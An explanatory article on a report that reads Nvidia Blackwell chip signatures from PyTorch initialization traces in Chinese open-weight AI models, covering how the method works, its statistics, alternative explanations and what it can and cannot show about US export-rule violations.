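# What Blackwell initialization traces in Chinese AI models show about US export-rule violations

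## The November 2026 report and the claim that export rules were broken

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DePue had examined AI models that Chinese companies released for anyone to download, and in six of them he found numerical patterns that match Blackwell, a generation of data-center chips from the US company Nvidia. The six models come from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a US government license, and nobody has publicly reported one.

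DePue said explicitly that the patterns do not show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone violated export controls. US officials and journalists had previously alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI used Blackwell chips, but they published no technical evidence. DePue's technical evidence comes entirely from the published models, so anyone with the files can examine it. But whether anyone broke US law depends on shipments, contracts and licenses, which the model files do not record.

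### Weights, training and open release

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To produce text, a computer turns the user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and predicts what comes next. The model's abilities depend on the values of those weights.

Developers arrive at these values in two steps. The first is initialization, in which the software gives every weight a starting value. This value is usually pseudorandom, which means that it looks random, but the software calculates it by a fixed procedure from a single number, the seed. At this point the model produces gibberish. The second step is training, in which the computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, repeatedly measuring how wrong its predictions are and adjusting the weights slightly to make the predictions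 less wrong.

Initialization writes each starting value once, which takes far less work than training. DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3, its December 2024 model, took 2,788,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia chips, a figure that the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited in testimony to a US House committee. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one such chip running for one hour.) DeepSeek also disclosed that it used 2,048 chips, so each ran for about 1,360 hours, or 57 days without a break.

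Some of a model's starting values survive training nearly intact, and these are called the initialization trace. Their arrangement depends on how many processor cores the chip that generated them had, so DePue could work out the type of chip from them. The trace reflects only the step that writes the starting values, so DePue has to infer which hardware was used for the weeks of training that follow.

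The method also needs the model's weights, which a developer can keep private by offering the model only as a service. Open-weight developers publish them. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, recounts how open-weight models became central to Chinese AI after the United States restricted exports of the most powerful training chips in October 2022, which is why DePue had so many Chinese models to examine. Developers often do not name their chips. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, a study by Hugging Face, the platform on which most of them publish, looked at the platform's 4,000 most-downloaded models in May 2026 and found that hardware choices varied widely and were seldom disclosed.

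### Hopper and Blackwell

Nvidia's Hopper generation includes the H100, H200 and H800. The newer Blackwell generation includes the B200 and B300, as well as the GB200 and GB300, which pair Blackwell GPUs with an Nvidia general-purpose processor. The chips differ in their number of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the processor cores mentioned above. Hopper chips of the kind whose traces appear in the Chinese models have 132 SMs, according to Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, a Russian account of DePue's work. The B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. DePue's method recovers the number of SMs and very little else about the chip.

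A Hopper reading therefore does not distinguish an H800 from an H200 or the standard server version of the H100, so it does not show that the chip was exported lawfully. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200 to China, and McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) notes that Washington had banned the H200 until then. A model from 2024 or 2025 with a Hopper trace could therefore have started on a chip that nobody was allowed to ship to China. Every Blackwell chip in DePue's results, by contrast, needs a license for China.

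### The readings, company by company

DePue set the newest models of the four companies beside their earlier ones:

| Company | Model | Released | Chip that made the starting weights | SMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Hopper (company disclosed H800) | 132 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | Blackwell B200 or B300 | 148 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Blackwell GB200 or GB300 | 152 |
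| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Hopper (company disclosed H800) | 132 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Hopper (company disclosed H800) | 132 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Blackwell GB200 or GB300 | 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | Blackwell GB200 or GB300 | 152 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | April 2026 | Hopper | 132 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | Blackwell B200 or B300 | 148 |
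| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | Hopper | 132 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | Blackwell GB200 or GB300 | 152 |

All four companies switched from Hopper to Blackwell, and none switched back. MiniMax and Ant Group each went from a Hopper release to a Blackwell release in about two months. The two DeepSeek models in the table are sixteen months apart, so it is much less certain when DeepSeek switched. DeepSeek's two V4 models came out in the same month and point to different Blackwell chips, which suggests that the company had access to at least two kinds of machine.

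Moonshot AI's case is less clear. Six weeks before Kimi K3, the company posted Kimi K2.7-Code, which builds on its Hopper-era weights but contains a small part that matches the B200 or B300, so one published file can apparently hold traces of two chip generations. Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be K3 with further training. If so, the six models come from five separate initializations, and the K3.1-Pro reading adds little to the K3 reading.

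Much of the Chinese industry shows no such change. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all still match Hopper. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops models, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialized AI chips of another kind, and DePue found no Nvidia trace in it. These results make the Blackwell readings more believable, because a method that was only picking up a quirk of recent software should return Blackwell for all recent models. The results do not show that the other companies have avoided Blackwell, since a developer could initialize a model on a Hopper machine and train it on newer chips, and the trace would still match Hopper.

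DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware, and the readings agreed with the developers every time. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, DePue confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips as well. A search through some 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout will turn up a few strong matches by chance, so DePue measured each match in sigma, which is how far a result stands above what random variation would give. In a search of that size, chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six models lies between 49 and 1,385 sigma.

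### Five premises between the trace and a violation

To get from these readings to a breach of US export rules, one has to accept five things:

1. Blackwell chips made the models' starting weights.
2. Blackwell chips also did the training.
3. The chips went to a place or a company that could receive them only under a US license.
4. No license covered the transfer, and no exception to the license requirement applied.
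5. Some identifiable party made the transfer or knowingly took part in it.

DePue's measurements directly address premise 1. The only other explanation DePue identified is a specially configured chip from AMD, Nvidia's main US competitor. DePue excluded this for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. Even if the AMD explanation were correct, the legal question would remain, because the United States also restricts exports of that hardware to China.

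Premise 2 is an inference, and DePue presents it as one: the trace supports the idea that Blackwell did the training, without proving it. A developer can create the weights on one machine and move them to another, as Antipov points out. A good deal hangs on this premise, because DePue's estimates of scale assume it. The calculation starts from a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

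Active parameters are the weights the model uses for any one piece of text, and tokens are the word fragments that the software cuts its training text into. DePue divided the result by the computing a Blackwell chip can do at 35% of its theoretical speed, and spread the work over two to three months (six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash).

| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Most likely number | Most Blackwell chips |
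|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

The ranges are wide, though the same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. At roughly $70,000 a chip, the five clusters together would cost more than half a billion dollars. The estimated cluster sizes and cost depend on premise 2, since making the starting weights does not require a cluster that large.

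DePue derived the $70,000 price from a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips, worth more than $2.5 billion, were going into data centers in Malaysia for use by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A Chinese company can therefore use Blackwell chips that are outside China, which is the difficulty with premise 3. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted by China Money Network, said two days before DePue published that the chips can sit in Malaysia in full compliance with the rules while a customer in Shenzhen logs in.

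Premise 3 includes the phrase "a place or a company" because whether a transfer needed a license can depend on who received the chips and who owned the recipient, as well as on the country. A Chinese firm might, for example, buy chips through a subsidiary abroad and keep them there. In June, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US officials worried a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies acquire Blackwell chips this way. New guidance aimed to close the gap.

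On premise 4, DePue notes that nobody has reported a license for exporting any of these chips to China. That is some evidence that none exists, but it is weaker than a statement from the agency that issues the licenses. Premise 5 is needed because a particular person or company must have committed the violation. The company that trained a model may never have bought, shipped or owned a chip. A reseller, server maker or data center operator may have done all of that, with or without knowing who would use the hardware.

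### What "trained on banned chips" and "export rules were broken" each require

People draw two claims from DePue's findings. One is that the companies trained their models on banned chips, as in a Tom's Hardware headline about an allegation that several of the models "were trained using banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs". This claim requires premises 1 and 2 if "banned" describes a type of chip that nobody may ship to China without a license. Many readers will take the word to mean that these particular chips were contraband, which also requires premises 3 and 4.

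The claim that export rules were broken depends on premises 1, 3, 4 and 5, but not on premise 2. If a smuggler brings a single Blackwell server into China without the required license, the export is unlawful whether the server trains a model for three months, only sets the starting weights, or is never used. The amount of training does affect how serious the case is, and perhaps how likely it is that someone noticed.

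So neither claim implies the other. A company that rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia under a lawful contract could have trained its whole model on them without breaking the rules. If another company initialized a model on a smuggled Blackwell server and trained it on Hopper chips, it would have benefited from a breach without having trained on Blackwell. The trace could look the same in both cases. A match of 1,385 sigma is strong evidence for premise 1, but even a stronger match would not show who owned the chips or what license the owner held.

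## How a chip leaves a trace in a model's starting weights

Premise 1, that Blackwell chips made the starting weights, depends on how software fills a model with random numbers. A GPU does this with hundreds of thousands of threads running in parallel, and a chip with more SMs uses more threads. Each thread writes its numbers at intervals equal to the total number of threads. So anyone who can reproduce the surviving starting values can work out the thread count, and from that the number of SMs.

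### How PyTorch fills an array

A language model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called arrays. A single array can hold hundreds of millions of weights. DePue's method applies to models that developers initialized with PyTorch, a widely used free software library for AI. Before training, PyTorch fills the arrays with random values, typically drawn from a bell curve centered on zero.

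The process begins with the seed, a whole number from 0 to 2^64 − 1 (about 18 billion billion). Developers can set the seed by hand so that they can repeat an experiment. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a program that starts from the same seed in the same environment will produce the same series of random numbers every time, as long as nothing else in the program varies.

On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch turns the seed into random-looking numbers with a procedure called Philox. Philox takes three inputs: the seed, the number of the thread, and a counter of how far that thread has got. It scrambles these in ten rounds of multiplication and mixing, and each calculation gives four new numbers. Many other generators compute each number from the one before, but Philox can calculate the thousandth number of thread 50,000 without calculating any of the others first. This lets the chip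 generate numbers in parallel and makes it easier to reconstruct them long afterwards.

The threads then write their numbers into the array in a pattern programmers call a grid-stride loop. With T threads, thread 1 writes its first number in place 1, thread 2 writes its first number in place 2, and so on up to thread T. Each thread then moves ahead T places and writes its second number, so thread 1 fills place T + 1. This repeats until the array is full.

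This arrangement helps identify hardware only by accident. PyTorch's developers chose it because it is fast, according to PyTorch's *Move THCTensor_(uniform) to ATen (#20292)*, the note that accompanied an early switch to Philox and the grid-stride loop. In their test on Nvidia V100 chips, two generations older than Hopper, the new code filled an array of 33.6 million values in 0.17 milliseconds, compared with 0.50 for the old code.

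The rule for any place in the array is short. Counting places and threads from zero, as the software does:

thread = remainder of (place ÷ T)

turn = place ÷ T, rounded down

The seed, the thread and the turn together determine the value. Since T appears in both lines, changing T changes the value in almost every place, even with the same seed.

### An example with 48 workers and 40 workers

*What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), a short guide to DePue's report, explains the effect with numbers small enough to check by hand. Its example has a long row of empty boxes and a team of workers. Each worker holds a list of numbers determined by the seed.

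| Number | Place with 48 workers | Place with 40 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1, first number | 1 | 1 |
| Worker 1, second number | 49 | 41 |
| Worker 1, third number | 97 | 81 |
| Worker 40, first number | 40 | 40 |
| Worker 40, second number | 88 | 80 |

Worker 1 has the same numbers in both cases, but all except the first land in different boxes. Box 41 is the first box whose contents change. In the larger team, worker 41 fills it with its first number. The smaller team has only 40 workers, so worker 1 fills it with its second number.

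The two rows agree only in the first 40 boxes. Owen says 6% of the values overlap in DePue's version of the example, which fits a row of about 650 boxes. The matching boxes would be a smaller share of a longer row, falling to 0.004% in a row of a million.

### From SMs to threads

PyTorch works out T from two properties of the chip, the number of SMs and the most threads that one SM can hold at a time. The calculation takes up a few readable lines in PyTorch's *rng_prims.py*, a source code file from version 2.6 of the library. PyTorch groups threads into blocks of 256. On the Hopper and Blackwell chips at issue here, an SM holds up to 2,048 threads, which makes eight blocks. For a large array, then:

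T = number of SMs × 8 × 256 = number of SMs × 2,048

| Chips | SMs | Threads | First three places that thread 1 fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | 1; 270,337; 540,673 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 1; 303,105; 606,209 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 1; 311,297; 622,593 |

The H100 SXM is the standard server version of the H100. A chip's memory, clock speed and connections to other chips don't affect the calculation, so the three Hopper chips in the first row leave the same trace.

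Suppose a model has 4,096 weights for each token. Counting from zero, the first weight of token number 100,000 is at place 409,600,000 in the array. On a Hopper chip, thread 40,960 fills it on turn 1,515. On a B200, thread 106,496 fills it on turn 1,351, and on a GB200, thread 245,760 fills it on turn 1,315. Philox gives unrelated values for these three combinations of thread and turn, so the weight would start out different on each type of chip.

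Small arrays show no such difference. If an array has fewer weights than the chip has threads, each weight gets the first number from its own thread. An array of 200,000 weights would therefore have the same layout on Hopper and Blackwell. The layouts differ between Hopper and Blackwell only in arrays of more than 270,336 weights, and between a B200 and a GB200 only in arrays of more than 303,104. The main arrays of a language model are far larger. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, and the threads of a Hopper chip pass over it about 62 times.

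PyTorch users had already run into this effect by accident. In *Randn output differs locally vs Google Colab instance with same seed*, a discussion on the PyTorch forum, a user compared a laptop with a machine on Google's cloud service Colab. The same seed gave identical values up to the 10,240th and different values after that. The laptop had a GeForce GTX 950M, a chip with five SMs of 2,048 threads each, or 10,240 threads in total. At the next value, the laptop's first thread was starting its second turn, while the cloud machine still had unused threads. A second user got the same value as Colab on a GTX 1050 Ti, which makes sense if both chips have more than 10,240 threads. Nobody in the discussion worked out the cause. One participant said the difference was expected because PyTorch does not guarantee identical results on different devices.

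A small array that comes after a large one can contain different values on Hopper and Blackwell chips, even though its own layout is the same on both. PyTorch can fill many arrays in turn from one seed, and after each array it moves the counter forward so that the next one does not repeat the same numbers. The size of this step also depends on T. By the formula in PyTorch's code, an array of ten million weights moves the counter forward by 40 on a Hopper chip and by 36 on either kind of Blackwell. Anyone who reconstructs an array therefore has to get both the seed and the counter right.

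A developer can also avoid leaving the trace, perhaps unintentionally, by generating the starting weights on the computer's ordinary processor, the CPU. PyTorch uses a different generator there, and its output doesn't depend on SMs. In another forum discussion, *A6000 produce wrong results*, a user was puzzled that two Nvidia cards gave different answers. A reply suggested generating the numbers on the CPU and then copying them to the GPU, "so that you use the same numbers across all devices." Starting weights made this way contain no trace of a GPU's layout, whatever chips later train the model.

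### Why some starting values survive training

Training adjusts a model's weights many thousands of times, but some weights barely change. A language model has an array with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and developers often leave spare rows for tokens that never occur in the training text. Training adjusts these spare rows little or not at all, so, as Owen explains, their weights keep their starting values almost exactly.

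Antipov reports that DePue used standard PyTorch on a B300 to reproduce 461 of 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Of these, 445 matched exactly, down to the last binary digit. An H100 did not reproduce the rows. Much less survived in Kimi K3, where DePue had 13 rows to work with. A GB200 reproduced all 13. Each row in a model of this kind holds thousands of weights, so even 13 rows provide many values to compare.

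The remaining weights change, often by a lot, but they keep what DePue calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. A trained weight is roughly its starting value plus the sum of the adjustments made during training. Those adjustments mostly reflect the training text, but the starting value remains a small part of the total.

A simple calculation shows why this can be enough. Suppose the adjustments are unrelated to the starting values and vary ten times as much. The correlation between the starting weights and the trained ones is then

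1 ÷ √(1 + 10²) ≈ 0.1

A relationship this weak can't be detected from a single weight, but it can be detected across many. Two unrelated lists of N numbers typically have a correlation of only about 1 ÷ √N, which is 0.001 for a million weights, so a correlation of 0.1 would be about 100 sigma above chance. If the adjustments varied a hundred times as much as the starting values, the correlation would fall to 0.01, which is still 10 sigma with a million weights. The factors of ten and a hundred are illustrative, but in general a very faint trace can be detected when there are enough weights to compare.

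Other research supports the idea that starting weights have lasting effects. *SeedPrints* (2025) presents a method for identifying which random seed a language model was initialized with. Even before training, a model's random starting weights determine which tokens it favors. In experiments on models designed like Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, *SeedPrints* found that these biases were weak but remained statistically detectable throughout training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also found that biases from initialization persist after training, and proposes using them to identify a model throughout its life.

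This makes DePue's starting point somewhat more believable. But both papers are about identifying a seed or a model, and a bias in a model's token preferences is different from the exact value of a weight at a given position. Inferring a number of SMs from the surviving values relies on PyTorch's code and DePue's own tests.

### Searching for the seed and the thread count

DePue had the finished weights but not the seeds, which developers have no particular reason to publish. The only way to find a seed is to try a great many. In outline, going by Owen's summary, the search works like this:

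1. Choose a possible seed and a possible thread count.
2. Calculate the values that this pair would have put into the array.
3. Compare them with the published weights in the same places.
4. Repeat with other pairs, and keep the one that matches best.
5. Test that pair, without adjusting it, on weights that played no part in the search.

If the seed is wrong, the calculated values have no relationship to the published ones. The same is true if the seed is right but the thread count is even slightly wrong, except in the places at the very start of the array where the layouts agree. The two Blackwell layouts, with 148 and 152 SMs, differ by less than 3%, so they would be hard to tell apart if a small error in the thread count still gave a fairly good match.

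The last step tests the chosen pair on fresh weights to guard against chance matches among Unemployment Labs' 6 trillion combinations. A pair that matched by chance fits only the weights used to select it, so its correlation should drop to about zero there, while the true pair should still match. DePue fixed the pair before this test, so it is a single attempt, and its result needs no correction for the trillions of earlier failures.

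There are about 18 billion billion possible seeds, so six trillion combinations could cover only about one seed in three million, even if they all used the same thread count. The search can succeed only if the developer's seed is in the range DePue tried. This matters less in practice because people who set a seed by hand often type a short number such as 42 or 1234. If a developer let the computer pick from the full range, the search would almost certainly miss the seed.

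A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The search found no match for Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which fits the company's account of its chips, but an unusual seed, initialization on a CPU, or custom software that fills arrays in another order could also have produced that result. PyTorch's own layout can change too. When its developers switched generators, they noted that the random numbers would be different from then on. A search that uses the wrong version of the procedure would normally find no match.

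Checking a result is far easier than finding it, because someone who already knows the seed and the thread count has only one combination to test instead of trillions. Antipov reports that DePue published code for this check along with samples of the weights, so other people can repeat part of the work without the search.

### What the seed and the thread count contain

A successful search yields a seed and a thread count. Dividing the thread count by 2,048 gives the chip's number of SMs. The natural candidate for 148 or 152 SMs is a Blackwell chip, although an AMD chip with an unusual configuration can match both layouts. The seed, which a developer typed in or the software supplied, carries no information about the hardware. It is mainly useful as evidence that two models share a starting point, as Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro do.

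Neither number contains a place, a date, an owner or a serial number, and better statistics would not change this, because it follows from how initialization works. PyTorch calculates the starting values from the seed, the thread numbers, the counter, the size of the array and the settings for the bell curve. The calculation does not use the computer's clock or network address, which individual chip it is running on, or how many other chips the developer had.

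Two B200 servers, one in Shenzhen and one in Malaysia, would generate starting weights identical to the last bit if they ran the same version of PyTorch with the same settings and seed. The weights would also be the same whether the developer had bought the server, rented it, or received it from a smuggler.

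## How strong the Blackwell match is and what else could produce it

Premise 1 could be wrong if DePue's matches are coincidences, or if something other than a Blackwell chip wrote the starting weights in the same layout. The statistics rule out coincidence about as firmly as statistics can. They can't rule out the second possibility, and assessing it requires tests on real chips and some judgment about how AI companies behave.

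### What chance can produce in 6 trillion tries

Each combination of seed and chip layout in DePue's search gets a score in sigma. If the combination is wrong, the score is just noise, usually between −2 and 2, and larger scores quickly become rare. The chance that one wrong combination scores above x is roughly

e^(−x²/2)

where e is about 2.718. Multiplying this by N, the number of combinations tried, gives roughly how many will score above x by luck. The best lucky score should lie about where that number falls to one:

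N × e^(−x²/2) = 1

x = √(2 ln N)

For 6 trillion combinations, the natural logarithm ln N is 29.4, so x is √58.8, or about 7.7. Unemployment Labs puts the figure at about 8. A more exact calculation gives about 7.3, so a benchmark of 8 slightly overstates what chance alone would produce.

Searching harder barely improves the best lucky score:

| Combinations tried | Best score expected by luck |
|---|---|
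| 1 million | 5.3 sigma |
| 1 billion | 6.4 sigma |
| 6 trillion | 7.7 sigma |
| 6 quadrillion | 8.5 sigma |

The lowest of the six models' best scores is 49 sigma. To reach that by luck, DePue would have had to try a number of combinations more than 500 digits long. The weakest individual test that DePue reports reaches 20 sigma, which would take about 10^87 tries to match by luck. That is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

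Such numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because they assume that the scores of wrong combinations follow a bell curve exactly, even very far from the center, and that the weights are unrelated to each other. Real weights may well break these assumptions. But even if chance scores were spread twice as widely as DePue assumed, the highest would be about 16, still below the score of the weakest test.

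The differences between the models' scores mostly reflect how much of the starting values survived. A score is roughly the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of weights compared, so even a perfect match across 2,400 weights reaches only 49 sigma. The highest score, 1,385, requires a near-perfect match across about 1.9 million weights. The 469 rows that DePue selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash would contain that many if each row had about 4,100 weights, so the top score may well belong to that model. Kimi K3's 13 rows alone could not produce a score near that. Both models' scores are still far too high to be luck, so K3's Blackwell reading is no more likely to be a fluke.

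The scores show that the starting values follow a layout for 148 or 152 processor cores (SMs). Jones (2026), in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim*, reproduces DePue's chart of the correlation for three models. It peaks at 132 SMs for DeepSeek-V3, at 148 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and at 152 for Kimi K3. But any other device or program that filled the arrays in the same order would produce the same peak and sigma, so a higher score would not help distinguish Blackwell chips from these alternatives.

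### Checks on known models and real chips

High scores would also mean little if DePue had misunderstood how PyTorch arranges its numbers, or if a mistake in the code favored one answer. The 24 correct readings on models with publicly known hardware are some evidence against both.

Still, with only 24 models, a method that got one in ten wrong would have about an 8% chance of making no mistakes, so the check rules out a method that fails often but not one that fails occasionally.

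A match between a reading and the chip a developer named is also weaker evidence when several chips give the same reading. A reading of 132 SMs would have matched any of the three Hopper chips a developer could have named, and each of the two Blackwell readings fits two chips.

The most useful of the 24 models is probably Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report names the GB200, and DePue's method gives 152 SMs for it, the same as for Kimi K3. Without a model like this, the check could have shown that the method recognizes Hopper but little about Blackwell. The evidence is slightly indirect because the report names the GB200 for one phase of training, while the trace comes from initialization.

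The search only calculates what a chip with a given number of SMs should write. DePue checked the calculation on physical chips, using a B300 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and, as Jones reports, a rented GB200 for Kimi K3. These tests show that the calculation is right.

Nobody has reported such a test for the other four models. However, all six models use one of two layouts, and DePue tested a real chip for each, the B300 (148 SMs) and the GB200 (152 SMs). A separate hardware test of MiniMax-M3 would therefore mostly repeat the B300 test.

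Earlier independent research supports parts of the method. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes how an auditor can repeat someone else's training run and check that the results agree, which requires both parties to use the same random numbers. Tests on five types of Nvidia GPU found that PyTorch gave identical arrays from the same seed only up to 40,960 values. At 40,961, one of the five chips began to differ from the rest. PyTorch's formula gives 40,960 threads for a chip with, for example, 40 SMs of 1,024 threads each, so the difference begins where a layout effect would be expected. The paper preceded DePue's report by more than two years and was not about Chinese models or export rules.

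*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) provides separate evidence that a seed can be recovered from a trained model. It reports recovering one from weights that training had left unchanged, though with a different random number generator. That generator has an internal state of 19,968 bits, and each unchanged weight provides 24 equations that the state must satisfy. In one case, 833 unchanged weights and 31 relations that always hold left only one possible state and one possible seed.

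The same work explains how an "untouched" weight, one that the training text never affects, can still change. Many training programs shrink every weight by a tiny fraction at each step. Here the fraction was one part in two million, and the solution reversed this shrinkage through all 392 steps. If a whole row shrinks by the same fraction, its correlation with the starting values stays at 1 even though the individual numbers no longer match exactly. This may be why some of DePue's rows match almost perfectly but not to the last digit. However, the result does not replicate DePue's, because it recovers a seed and provides no evidence about the number of SMs.

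### An AMD chip with half its units in use

The MI300X is the AMD chip that can produce the same layouts as Blackwell. PyTorch uses the number of compute units, AMD's name for its processor cores, as it uses the number of SMs on an Nvidia chip. According to Chips and Cheese's *Testing AMD's Giant MI300X* (2024), the MI300X has 304 compute units, spread evenly over eight smaller chips. With all of them active, it would have twice as many threads as a GB200 and leave a quite different layout. But Owen reports that a user can limit it to 148 or 152 units, and DePue confirmed that its layouts then match those of the two kinds of Blackwell.

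To tell the vendors apart, DePue looked at how each chip carries out a single calculation. Philox works in whole numbers, so Nvidia and AMD chips should get identical output from it. The software then converts these whole numbers into values on a bell curve, using functions such as logarithms that chips can only approximate. Two vendors' approximations may differ in the last binary digit.

In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue found 377 surviving values for which Nvidia and AMD chips give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them slightly. It is very hard to see how an AMD chip could have produced Nvidia's version of the last digit in 363 values.

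Small numerical differences do not always identify hardware reliably. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) recorded numerical fingerprints on a range of Nvidia cards. One card, the RTX 4000 Ada, gave different fingerprints under two versions of the software, while three other cards shared the same fingerprint. Software versions could therefore affect DePue's test too. The wrong version of AMD's software might make DePue miss a real AMD match, but it would not create hundreds of matches with Nvidia, so the result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash looks sound.

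The test was inconclusive for the other five models because it needs values that survive to the last digit, which are much rarer than values that survive approximately. A real GB200 reproduced Kimi K3's pattern, but AMD hardware remains possible even there because an MI300X set to 152 units should reproduce it too.

| Model | SMs in the layout | Physical chip that reproduced it | AMD excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
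| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 148 | B300 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 152 | None reported | No |
| Kimi K3 | 152 | GB200 | No |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | 152 | None reported | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | 148 | None reported | No |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 152 | None reported | No |

DePue considers AMD very unlikely for these five because, as Owen explains, a company would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the machine that made the starting weights belonged to the training cluster. If it did not, a single oddly configured AMD server would be enough. Also, 152 is exactly half of the MI300X's 304 units, so a company that divided each chip into two equal halves would get the 152-unit layout without aiming for it. Four of the five models have that layout. A setting of 148 is harder to explain, since it leaves out four more units for no obvious reason.

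Even so, Blackwell seems much more likely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out in the same month as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which certainly does not come from AMD. Earlier models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group point to Nvidia. On the AMD theory, all of these companies changed supplier within a few months, split or restricted their new chips, and happened to choose settings that match Nvidia's newest products. The Blackwell theory only requires that they bought or rented the next generation of the chips they already used. The case against AMD is still weaker for these five models than for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because it rests on a judgment about companies rather than a measurement.

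If AMD chips turned out to explain the trace in one of the models, there would still be a question of whether export rules were broken, because the MI300X is also restricted. But an investigator would have to look for a different seller and license, and DePue's estimates of cluster size would no longer apply because they use Blackwell's speed.

An export license may also be more plausible for the MI300X than for Blackwell. The US allows exports of Nvidia's H200, a Hopper chip, under certain conditions, including a 25% tariff, but still bars exports of Blackwell, according to a TechCrunch report that Owen cites. AMD's MI300X dates from the Hopper period, and Chips and Cheese tested it in 2024 as a challenger to Nvidia's H100.

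### Other Nvidia chips

Configuring a Hopper chip differently can't make it look like a Blackwell chip. Software can restrict a chip to fewer SMs than it has, which is how the MI300X gets down to 152, but it can't add any. An H100, H200 or H800 has only 132.

Gaming cards don't explain the traces either. Recent ones hold 1,536 threads per SM, while Hopper and the data-center Blackwell chips hold 2,048. A recent gaming card would need 197⅓ or 202⅔ SMs to produce the two Blackwell thread counts of 303,104 and 311,296, and a chip can't have a fraction of an SM.

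### Starting weights copied from another model

Developers of open-weight models often build on existing weights, which may be someone else's. Copying those weights also copies the trace. Premise 1 could therefore be true while the conclusion people draw from it is false, if the Blackwell chip that made the starting weights belonged to whoever made the original model.

Traces do pass from one model to another in this way, as the Hopper trace in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7-Code shows.

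Copying should be fairly easy to detect, because a copied array has the same seed and layout as the original. It must also have the same dimensions, unless the company cut it down or extended it. DePue's main findings mention one shared seed among the six models, between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, both from Moonshot AI. A shared layout alone would not reveal a copy. Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra have the same layout, which shows only that both started on the same kind of chip.

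The shared seed does not quite prove that K3.1-Pro is K3 with further training, since Moonshot AI could have initialized a new model with its usual seed. But until someone shows that K3.1-Pro was trained from scratch, its match should not count as a second observation. If K3 matches because it inherited its weights or was initialized on an AMD chip, the same explanation very likely applies to K3.1-Pro.

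The small Blackwell part of Kimi K2.7-Code is better evidence that Moonshot AI had access to Blackwell more than once. It matches 148 SMs, while K3 matches 152, so the two must come from separate initializations. But K2.7-Code has less Blackwell material to examine, and DePue does not count it among the six Blackwell models.

### Software that imitates another chip

A program can also produce the Blackwell layout without a Blackwell chip, as DePue's search does. A developer could use similar code to fill a model's arrays on a Hopper chip or, more slowly, on a laptop.

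This is very unlikely to happen by accident. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) explains that PyTorch lets users set the seed and half of Philox's counter, and keeps the other half for dividing the work among threads. Ordinary users therefore have no setting that makes one chip number its threads like another, and would have to write their own version of the procedure to do it.

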